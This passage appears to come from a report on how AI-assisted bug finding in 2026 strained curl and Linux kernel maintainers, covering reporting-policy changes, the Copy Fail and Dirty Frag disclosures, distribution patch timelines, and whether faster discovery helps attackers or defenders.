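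Events that month supported him. The project moved a release forward to 14 October because one report described the first flaw in curl since 2023 that the team rated "high" (Stenberg, 2026, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). If every recent report involved AI, that one very probably did too. The other 21 vulnerabilities fixed in the release were less serious, which is typical. Nobody can tell which report is the serious one until someone has read it.

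### Forty-five vulnerabilities or five?

In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for regularly scanning open-source projects that sign up. On 5 November it received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts on the 45 reported vulnerabilities.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
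| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the very vulnerability it was meant to remove.

Whether this is a good result depends on what counts as a false positive. Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 identified something that needed fixing, an error rate of 9%. But the scanner reported all 45 as vulnerabilities, and 89% of them were not. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so they might have confirmed more of these findings a year earlier. Even so, 80% of the findings were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in 2026.

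Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but far too readily classified bugs as vulnerabilities. No user had ever run into most of these bugs. He wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. However, the severity ratings were modest, unlike the earlier Claude ratings that Garrity examined. Of the 45, 44 were low and one was medium.

### Duplicates on the kernel's security list

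Willy Tarreau, who wrote the kernel's threat model, described the change on the kernel's security list in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted on 3 April. The table shows his figures alongside curl's.

| Period | curl | Kernel security list |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2 reports a week | 2 or 3 a week |
| 2025 | 3 or 4 a week | About 10 a week |
| Spring 2026 | More than 1 a day | 5 to 10 a day |

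Tarreau says all the additional reports in 2025 were worthless. Most reports in 2026 were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to deal with them. "Correct" probably means only that the bug was real, since most reports to the list still concern ordinary bugs.

Tarreau also said that maintainers had started getting duplicate reports every day, when two people found the same bug with the same tool or slightly different ones. Keeping reports private makes this worse, because the second finder can't see the first report. Maintainers then have to read far enough into a long report to recognise the bug.

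Linus Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" on 17 May, when he released the fourth test version of Linux 7.1. He blamed people who ran the same AI tools on the same code, and considered private handling of such bugs a waste of everyone's time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* described the reports as useless, which could mislead readers into thinking they were false. A duplicate report of a real bug is accurate, but maintainers learn nothing from it. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes Torvalds warning anyone who finds a bug with AI that "the chances are somebody else found it too".

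### The kernel's new rules

Tarreau had proposed changes to the reporting rules earlier that month (Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*), and Torvalds pointed to them in his message. Jonathan Corbet passed the changes on to Torvalds and wanted to publish them quickly, hoping that some reporters "might actually read and pay attention to it" (Linux kernel, *Merge tag 'docs-7.1-fixes'*).

The private list is now only for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and threaten many users. Reporters should send everything else to the maintainers of the affected code or to a public list. Bugs found with AI count as public from the start. Experienced reporters no longer need to copy the security team on every message to a large group of maintainers.

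The Linux kernel documentation also explains how to write an AI-assisted report. The report should be short, in plain text, and begin with a clear summary. The sender should describe only what the bug can be shown to allow, not theoretical consequences. The sender should have the AI tool read the kernel's security rules, check the bug against the current code and write a fix. The sender should also test both the fix and the reproducer, which is the code that triggers the bug. Someone has to be available to answer questions, and maintainers may drop a report if the sender can't discuss it properly.

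These rules shift work from a few maintainers to many reporters. That is fair, since the reporters chose to run the search, but the rules work only if reporters follow them, and the people who cause the most trouble are the least likely to read them. Telling the AI tool to read the rules may work better, because an agent can follow a long list of formatting requirements that a person in a hurry would skip.

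### Does asking for proof and a patch help?

Running a reproducer is a good way to catch invented flaws. For example, none of the demonstrations that came with the fake SQLite advisories caused a crash, so a maintainer who ran them could have rejected the claims without studying the code.

But requiring proof no longer limits the number of reports much. Stenberg wrote in October that writing a reproducer, once one of the hardest parts of a reporter's work, now takes "a prompt or two". Meeting the requirement now depends mainly on access to a decent model rather than on skill and patience. It still protects maintainers from false reports, but they have to handle all the true ones.

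The evidence that attached patches help maintainers is mixed. When Tarreau proposed the rules, he wrote that reports typically meet the kernel's standards if the sender has verified both the problem and the fix. He gave no figures, and careful people probably send better reports whether or not they attach a patch. At curl, a patch saves less work, because fixing a flaw is usually quick once the team has confirmed and understood it. Many of OSS Scanner's findings came with patches. A few of these patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix.

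Reporters who stay involved can help much more. Over about a year, engineers at Aisle, which builds AI tools for finding flaws, found 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person, and contributed several dozen commits. Stenberg credits the company's "team of skilled humans" as well as its accurate findings (Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*). This is good evidence that a project can handle many AI findings when capable people help with them, but few companies give a single project that much attention.

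### Handling reports in public

Since 26 October 2026, curl has dealt with most vulnerabilities in public. The current policy from curl contains these rules:

- The project pays no rewards.
- Reporters send flaws of high or critical severity, or of doubtful severity, privately through HackerOne.
- They post flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, ideally with a patch.
- The project does not accept vulnerability reports by email.
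- Reporters should explain the problem briefly in their own words and not paste in long AI-generated text.
- The project eventually publishes every report, valid or not.

A maintainer first labels a suspected vulnerability on GitHub as needing assessment. Anyone may then comment before the team decides whether it is a vulnerability and how serious it is. The team can reconsider if someone later makes a convincing objection (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*).

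Each report still takes as much work under the new policy, but Stenberg hopes that more people will share it and that outsiders will notice when a fix is incomplete. Researchers already use AI to check each published fix for omissions and for similar mistakes elsewhere, and he would like them to do this before the release instead of afterwards. But attackers can read the reports too, and have slightly longer to use a flaw before the fixed version comes out (Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

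The policy keeps the most dangerous flaws private. In recent years the team could quickly tell that over 90% of submissions were below high severity, so most reports can be handled publicly. Somebody might post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, but Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because reporters almost never understate a problem.

The kernel's developers instead decide whether a bug should be reported publicly or privately by how it was found, reasoning that anyone with a similar tool could find a flaw that one person found with AI. That reasoning is better supported for easy finds than for the most difficult ones. A flaw that took an unreleased model and a large budget to find may stay unknown to others for months, and a public description would then reveal it to attackers. The kernel's developers do tell people who are unsure whether a bug is a security matter to report it privately.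 Curl's rule avoids this problem by keeping reports of serious flaws private, but people can still unknowingly send duplicates of those reports.

It is too early to say whether either approach works. When curl received the 45 findings from OSS Scanner, Stenberg posted them as public issues over several days. By 18 November, 13 days after the email, the team had given an initial verdict on all of them and dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. That is fast, but the figures don't show how much outsiders helped. For the kernel, the obvious test would be to compare the number of duplicate reports before and after the May rules, but nobody appears to have published those counts.

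### Raising the bar for a vulnerability

The curl team also considered dismissing all low-severity vulnerabilities. They decided against it because a reporter can appeal under the CVE Program's rules, and someone else would then assign the CVE number. Instead, they have become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Many recent reports involve combinations of options that hardly anybody would use, or failures that happen every time, so a programmer would notice them at once. Stenberg wants to treat more of these as ordinary bugs.

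This also saves work outside curl, because distributions and companies check whether each published CVE affects them. But the team may misjudge how people use the program. A combination of options that looks absurd to its developers may be in use at a company that has never contacted them. Since the team still fixes the bug and discusses it in public, a misjudgment mostly means that users get less warning. It also makes curl's vulnerability counts harder to compare from year to year.

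### Limits and bans

Proposed code changes have become a burden too. In October Stenberg described a steep rise in proposals prepared with AI, some of them poor. He suspected that some contributors pasted in an AI-written explanation because they didn't understand the change themselves. The project now limits each contributor to two open proposals, whether or not they use AI.

That rule is easier to enforce than a ban on AI because nobody has to determine who wrote the code. But it slows down productive contributors, and people could get around it by opening a second account, as banned reporters did. Stenberg has not yet published any results.

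SQLite's developers refuse all AI-written code because they want to be sure every line is in the public domain. The ban serves that purpose well because they were already turning away nearly all outside code. They still accept bug reports from AI agents, so the ban can't reduce the number of reports, and it was never meant to.

A ban on AI-assisted reports would be harder to justify, since SQLite's releases show that such reports have uncovered many real bugs. It would also be nearly impossible to enforce. Stenberg can usually recognise AI text by its length and style, but a reporter could avoid detection by rewriting it in a few plain sentences, which would also improve the report.

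### Using AI to sort reports

A model could sort incoming reports before a person reads them. It could spot duplicates of earlier reports, shorten a report of several hundred lines, or run the reproducer. These tasks take little compute, and a person can check the results quickly.

Models are less promising for deciding which bugs are vulnerabilities, because that is the judgement they make worst. OSS Scanner classed 45 of its findings as vulnerabilities, and the maintainers reclassified 36 of them as ordinary bugs. The systemd developer in hanno's thread saw the same weakness and blamed it on the models' failure to understand complicated security rules. A filter that mistook vulnerabilities for ordinary bugs just as often would be worse, since it could hide a serious flaw among the trivial ones. People also disagree about borderline cases, as hanno pointed out in reply, so some of these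 errors are not unique to AI.

Curl's maintainers, by contrast, use AI tools themselves to analyse their code and review proposed changes. When they find a flaw this way, nobody has to report it, and they don't have to correspond with a reporter. According to Stenberg's slides, outside reports kept coming at a high rate after the maintainers started using these tools. Nobody can know how many more would have come without them.

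### A month without reports

From 1 July to 3 August 2026, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports, except from customers with paid support contracts. The developers also delayed the next release by two weeks to leave time for whatever had piled up (Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*).

The break worked for the maintainers, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days they felt relieved and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation, work that the reports had pushed aside. One person emailed a report anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. The CVE Program's rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws, but no such case came up. Several other projects also took a break.

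The pause did not slow the reports, and Stenberg had not expected it to. By October they were arriving faster than in May. He acknowledged in August that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained anything from the delay. The serious flaw that curl fixed in October shows the risk. If someone had found it on 1 July, the report would have waited a month unless it came from a paying customer. A month's rest may still be worth that risk if it keeps experienced maintainers from leaving for good, but the July pause can't show whether it is, because nothing went wrong.

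### More people and more money

The most direct way to handle too many correct reports is to add people. The kernel's security team added maintainers, and rsync got through its flood partly because six people joined Andrew Tridgell. But newcomers to a security team see flaws that are still secret, so a project can only take people it trusts, and experienced members must spend time training them. Publishing minor reports partly avoids these problems, because anyone may help with those.

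In May Stenberg asked companies that use curl in their products to buy support contracts so that the project could pay more developers, though he expected little to change. During the July pause, a contract was the only way to get a vulnerability report handled, which gave companies another reason to buy one, but no new customers signed up.

The threat of an interruption raised no money, and Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. Some may also have needed more than six weeks to approve a contract, or assumed that somebody else would deal with an emergency. Each company benefits from the repairs whether or not it pays, so it has little reason to be the first to pay.

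Curl has no corporate owner and belongs to no umbrella organisation. Stenberg values this freedom but admits that it leaves the project short of resources. Support from existing customers lets some developers work on curl full-time, which is more than many projects have, but he wrote in October that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. Funding helps, but curl's experience doesn't show how much would be enough.

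### Removing old code

Kernel developers can also get rid of reports by removing the affected code. They have deleted the ISDN subsystem, which handled a kind of digital telephone connection that few people still use. Under the kernel's rules, reporters should use common sense about the code that remains. A file that has only one maintainer and hasn't changed for more than a year probably has almost no users, and a flaw in it isn't worth that maintainer's time. If a fix needs hardware so rare that nobody can test it, the bug is probably not a security matter.

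Removing a driver from the kernel removes any undiscovered flaws along with it, but older kernels still contain the code, and distributions may support those kernels for years. Anyone who depends on the deleted code has to maintain it themselves or stay on an old kernel that will eventually stop receiving fixes.

The one-year rule is riskier, since a file can go unchanged for a year simply because it works. Many users wanted rsync to stay as it was for that reason. Developers also can't solve most of the problem by removing code, because some of the worst flaws, including Carlini's NFS overflow, were in parts of the kernel that people still need.

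## Do the fixes reach users before attackers can use the flaws?

In the spring of 2026, many Linux users got the fix for Copy Fail, a serious kernel flaw, too late. The security company Theori had found the flaw with the help of its own AI tools, The Record reported. The kernel's developers merged the fix on 1 April, but most large distributions had not shipped it when the flaw became public four weeks later. Two days after that, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used.

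### Why a merged fix protects nobody yet

Merging a fix changes only the newest source code, which few people run. The kernel's developers then have to add the fix to the older versions they still support. For Copy Fail, FOSS Force (2026) lists repaired releases in seven older series. Each distribution also has to build and test its own packages. According to Red Hat's *Bug 2460538 (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026), the company, which sells Linux to businesses, issued 34 notices for this flaw between 4 and 19 May. It issued so many partly because its customers run many different versions.

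The owner then has to install the package and restart the machine, because the old kernel keeps running until the restart. Ubuntu installs security updates automatically within 24 hours by default, but a server that nobody restarts can keep running the vulnerable kernel for months after the fixed one is installed.

People have good reasons to put off a restart. According to Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026), Penn State University restarted its research computing cluster on 30 April to fix the Copy Fail flaw, and the restart killed every running job. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, offers a service called Livepatch that repairs the running kernel in memory without a restart, as Ubuntu's *Beyond Mythos* describes.

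### What a published fix gives away

Open-source developers mostly fix flaws in public, so anyone can see from a fix that older versions contain a flaw. In the invented example of the unchecked network message, anyone who reads the two-line patch learns that earlier versions accept messages that are too long.

A fix can still go unnoticed for a while. The description of the Copy Fail fix reads like routine cleanup and doesn't mention an attack, and developers add more than 1,500 changes to the kernel in a typical week. Nobody can read them all closely, but a language model can cheaply pick out the ones that look like security fixes. Vague descriptions therefore protect users from attackers less than they used to, and they still make it easy for distributions to miss urgent fixes.

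Someone else may also find the flaw before the fix is out, as the duplicate reports on the kernel's security list show. Publishing a discovery makes this more likely because it shows others where to look. Theori said its scans had found more flaws in the same area of the kernel as Copy Fail.

This matters for embargoes, the periods when finders and developers keep a flaw secret. Suppose nine other groups are searching the same code, and each has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw in any month. If the groups work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 10% during a seven-day embargo and about 75% during a 90-day embargo. Most of those finders might be honest, but the developers can't know that.

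### Copy Fail

Copy Fail had been in the kernel since 2017 and let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. Theori found it after about an hour of scanning, according to TechRadar. Theori reported the flaw privately on 23 March, and the kernel's developers merged a fix nine days later, according to the timeline in Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026).

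The kernel's team assigned the CVE number on 22 April, and Red Hat rated the flaw only "moderate". On 29 April Theori published a full description and a working exploit. A ready-made version for Metasploit, a popular toolkit for security testing, appeared the same day.

Users of most major distributions had to wait for a repaired kernel. CERT-EU, which helps to protect the EU's institutions from cyberattacks, then warned that no distribution had shipped one (CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026)). This was slightly overstated, because Fedora, which moves to new kernels quickly, already had the fix, and the newest Ubuntu release, 26.04, did not contain the flaw.

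| Distribution | What users could install | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fedora | Repaired kernel | Before 29 April |
| Ubuntu, releases before 26.04 | Stopgap that switched off the faulty component | 29 April |
| AlmaLinux | Repaired kernel | 1 May |
| Debian 11 | Repaired kernel | 2 May |
| SUSE | Repaired kernel | By 4 May |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10 | Repaired kernel | 4 May |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 | Repaired kernel | 5 May |
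| Rocky Linux | Repaired kernel | A day or two after Red Hat |
| Ubuntu, releases before 26.04 | Repaired kernel | By 19 May for at least some releases |

Most of these dates come from the distributions' own notices, including *Debian LTS Advisory DLA-4560-1* (Hutchings, 2026) and *USN-8277-1* (Ubuntu, 2026). SUSE's date is less certain because it comes from a comment in Red Hat's bug entry. The Rocky Linux estimate comes from Linuxfabrik's *Kernel Vulnerability 'Copy Fail' (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026), which also reports that Red Hat had released all its fixes by 13 May, six weeks after the merge.

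AlmaLinux normally follows Red Hat closely, but this time its developers did not wait for Red Hat. They built kernels with the original fix, asked users to test them, and released them to everyone on the evening of 1 May, according to AlmaLinux (2026). A small team can deliver an urgent kernel fix in about two days, though AlmaLinux has fewer versions to support than Red Hat.

Press reports made the repair look further along than it was. Nestor (2026), in *Copy Fail Linux Kernel Vulnerability Now Patched in Debian, Ubuntu, and Others*, listed Ubuntu as patched on 3 May, the day Canonical started an expedited round of building and testing repaired kernels (Canonical, *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule*, 2026). Ubuntu users had only the stopgap at that point. It could block the attack, but Stanescu (2026), in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege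 Escalation Vulnerability*, warned that it might break some programs that relied on the component.

On 1 May, CISA listed the flaw as already exploited. This was two days after the disclosure and three days before Red Hat released its first repaired kernel. The listing does not show how many machines attackers broke into, or whether anyone had worked out the flaw in April from the public fix. Copy Fail was most dangerous on machines that many people share, such as university clusters and hosting servers, because an attacker first needed an account or some other way to run a program on the machine.

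### Who should have warned the distributions?

Greg Kroah-Hartman pointed out that Copy Fail was one of the few kernel CVEs his team had given a severity score, and found it confusing that people had ignored it. In *CVE-2026-31431*, a reply on Openwall's security mailing list, Solar Designer (2026) tested that argument by counting the scores. The team had scored 168 CVEs on the same Saturday, four days before the disclosure. The scores ranged from 7.1 to 9.8, so Copy Fail's 7.8 did not make it stand out.

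Even the kernel's developers may not have known how serious the flaw was. *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (Greg KH, 2026) quotes a message, apparently also from Kroah-Hartman, which argues that nothing obviously set this flaw apart until the finder published the exploit. Another participant asked whether the finder's original report to the kernel's team included the exploit, which would mean the team had better evidence than it passed on.

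In another reply to critics, Kroah-Hartman asked whether the process was hostile only to "distros that do not follow the stable kernel releases". Fedora's experience supports him, since its users got the fix in a routine update before anyone knew they needed it. But many of Red Hat's customers pay for a kernel that changes as little as possible.

Solar Designer suggested that the kernel's team privately warn distributions about the few flaws likely to attract attention, usually about a week before disclosure and never more than 14 days before. A private mailing list for this already exists. After the exploit became public, Red Hat took five days to ship its first fix, so a week's notice would probably have let it release that fix on 29 April, though not the fixes for all its older products.

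Fewer finders may use the list in future. The security company Qualys called the list clearly beneficial because distributions had reviewed and tested patches and prepared their updates in advance. But in March 2026 Qualys announced that it would stop coordinating kernel flaws through the list because the distributions' rules differed too much from the kernel security team's.

### Dirty Frag

Distributions could have shipped the fix for Copy Fail in the four weeks before its disclosure, but they had no such chance with Dirty Frag, another flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Hyunwoo Kim found Dirty Frag after reading about Copy Fail and looking for similar flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. Kim reported it to the kernel's security team on 30 April, the day after the Copy Fail disclosure.

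On 7 May Kim also sent the details to the distributions' private list, under an embargo due to end on 12 May. Within hours, someone else published an exploit. Kim consulted the distributions' maintainers and, at their request, released a full description. At that point, Kim wrote, "no patch or CVE exists". A fix for one of Dirty Frag's two flaws was already in a public code repository, so Kim probably meant that distributions had no complete fix to ship.

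Code Mastery Centre's *Dirty Frag Exposed* (2026) reports that the third party worked backwards from the public fix. The blog is little known, and The Record did not know who the third party was, so a leak from the private list remains possible. If the blog is right, the five-day embargo protected only the description of the flaw, and anyone who understood the published fix could already work out much of that.

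SANS ISC, a centre that monitors internet attacks, noted that the early release also left administrators without CVE numbers, which many companies use to identify vulnerable machines. Both flaws later received numbers, and Debian released a kernel update that fixes them (*DSA-6253-1*).

Warning distributions a week ahead would have helped with Copy Fail, but with Dirty Frag even five days of secrecy was too long. Advance warning works best if the fix itself stays private until distributions have prepared their packages, as with PHP, where a small group worked in secret for two months. But then fewer people test the fix, and other researchers may find the flaw in the meantime. The kernel's rule is to treat AI-found bugs as public from the start, which avoids false confidence in secrecy but leaves users depending on fast updates and workarounds.

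### How distributions have sped up

Canonical announced in September 2026 that Ubuntu's kernels would move to a faster update schedule. Previously, a regular update took four weeks, and security updates followed a separate two-week cycle. Canonical had introduced that schedule in 2023, after critics said the company was slow to deliver patches for Zenbleed, a processor flaw (Sneddon (2026), in *Ubuntu speeds up kernel security updates as AI finds more CVEs*).

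All updates now follow the same two-week cycle, and a new cycle starts every week, so a new kernel comes out every week. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule*, Canonical's engineers collect fixes until a cut-off date. In the first week, they build the kernels and check that they start and run. In the second week, they test the kernels for regressions on many types of hardware and then release them.

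With weekly releases, a fix takes about two weeks to reach users if it just makes the cut-off, and about three if it just misses it. Attackers used Copy Fail within two days of its disclosure, so the new schedule alone would not have protected people from it. Canonical therefore also aims to publish a workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a disclosure, where a safe one exists.

Customers who can't wait may install a kernel after the first week, before the main tests. Fagioli (2026), in *AI is finding so many Linux bugs*, advises ordinary users not to rush into this. In November Canonical also opened Edge, an optional archive that gives Ubuntu Pro subscribers security patches before it has finished testing them (Zorz, 2026, *Ubuntu AI security patches are here*). Installing early makes sense for a company with its own test machines. Someone with a single server has to weigh the risk of an attack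 against the risk that a patch will break something, as happened when rsync security fixes broke backups.

In an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026), Canonical blames AI for turning bug discovery into "a highly automated engine". Canonical also cites the kernel team's practice of assigning CVE numbers liberally, so AI is a major reason for the change but not the only one.

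Debian still ships kernel fixes in large batches. One update on 29 September fixed 1,313 CVEs, according to Hermes (2026) in *Debian's 1,313-CVE Kernel Update*. That is almost two-thirds of the number Debian fixed across all its software in 2024. Users needed only one restart for the whole batch, but the fixes that were ready first had to wait for the update.

### Why AI discovery may favour defenders

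The defenders' main advantage is that old code contains a limited number of flaws, and each needs to be fixed in the source code only once. If developers remove flaws faster than they add new ones, attackers will eventually have fewer to find. Kroah-Hartman assumes that the kernel's backlog can be cleared, and estimates that this will take at least 18 months.

No one knows how many old flaws remain, and OpenAI's two kernel searches suggest that stronger models keep finding ones that earlier models missed. The rate of reports to curl was still increasing in October, while the surge of reports to SQLite had subsided by August.

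Checking new code could help even more. If developers catch a flaw before a release, it never reaches users, who then don't have to install a fix before attackers can use the flaw. Big Sleep found its first SQLite flaw before the code was released. Attackers can read new open-source code as soon as developers publish it, but the code usually takes weeks to appear in a release and longer to reach a distribution, which gives developers time to search it for flaws.

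Defenders also sometimes get the strongest models first, as with Mythos Preview. This lead helps only if developers can fix the flaws these models find before others get comparable models. By early November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

### Why it may favour attackers

Attackers benefit from every day between a fix's publication and its installation, and faster discovery can give them more known flaws to use. Suppose developers publish ten fixes a month for flaws that attackers could use against a server, and its owner takes two months to install each one. The server then has about 20 publicly known flaws at any time (10 × 2). If AI raises the number of fixes to 40 a month, the server has about 80, and the owner would have to cut the delay to two weeks to get back to 20. Although the software is improving, the server becomes easier to attack until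 fewer fixes are published or the owner installs them faster.

In the extreme case, a device no longer gets updates, so fixes never reach it. An old router or security camera may contain a Linux kernel that its maker stopped supporting years ago. The number of publicly known flaws in that kernel can only grow, and attackers learn about another one from each new fix. Replacing the device is often the only real remedy, and the owner may not know that it needs replacing.

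Attackers can also find flaws quickly, as the reported hour of scanning for Copy Fail suggests. An attacker needs only one working flaw out of all those a defender has to deal with. Attackers can also skip much of the work that slows defenders down, such as testing for regressions and agreeing on a publication date.

But more flaws do not necessarily lead to more attacks. Attackers are known to have used only 56 of the 2024 CVEs relevant to Debian, which suggests they already had more flaws than they wanted to use. Many flaws are also useless against a particular target. For example, most of OpenAI's kernel exploits were useless in Google's restricted test setting.

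On the evidence so far, attackers probably gain most in the first days after a serious flaw becomes public, and on devices that nobody updates. The defenders' advantage is likely to grow more slowly, mainly in programs whose developers have enough help to fix the flaws AI finds.

### Which measurements would settle the question?

The most useful figure would be the share of machines running a repaired version one day, one week and one month after a fix becomes public. The Copy Fail dates show only when distributions released their fixes. Ubuntu's 24-hour figure is a default setting for installing updates and doesn't include the restart. Download counts would have the same weakness, since a machine can download a new kernel and keep running the old one. An average update time could also mislead, because attackers look for the machines that take longest to update.

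Researchers would need to compare those figures with the time from a public fix to the first attack. CISA's list gives a latest possible date for the first attack on Copy Fail, but one case cannot show what is typical, and the list omits attacks that nobody notices. Separating flaws that AI found from the rest would also help. Researchers would have to independently verify cases such as Google's claim that it foiled an attack through SQLite.

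Developers need to know how often two people find the same flaw, and how many days apart, to decide how long embargoes should last. The kernel's security team receives duplicate reports every day, so it has the data to work this out. The figures would still leave out attackers' discoveries, because attackers do not report them.

Researchers could more easily test whether the number of old flaws is falling. OpenAI could rerun its July system on a newer kernel with the same model and budget. If it found far fewer than 166 flaws, that would be good evidence that repairs are reducing the number of flaws that model can find. The October run can't provide this evidence because the budget had changed and the model probably had too. A rerun would provide little evidence about flaws that only a stronger model can find, so researchers would have to run the same test with each new generation of models.
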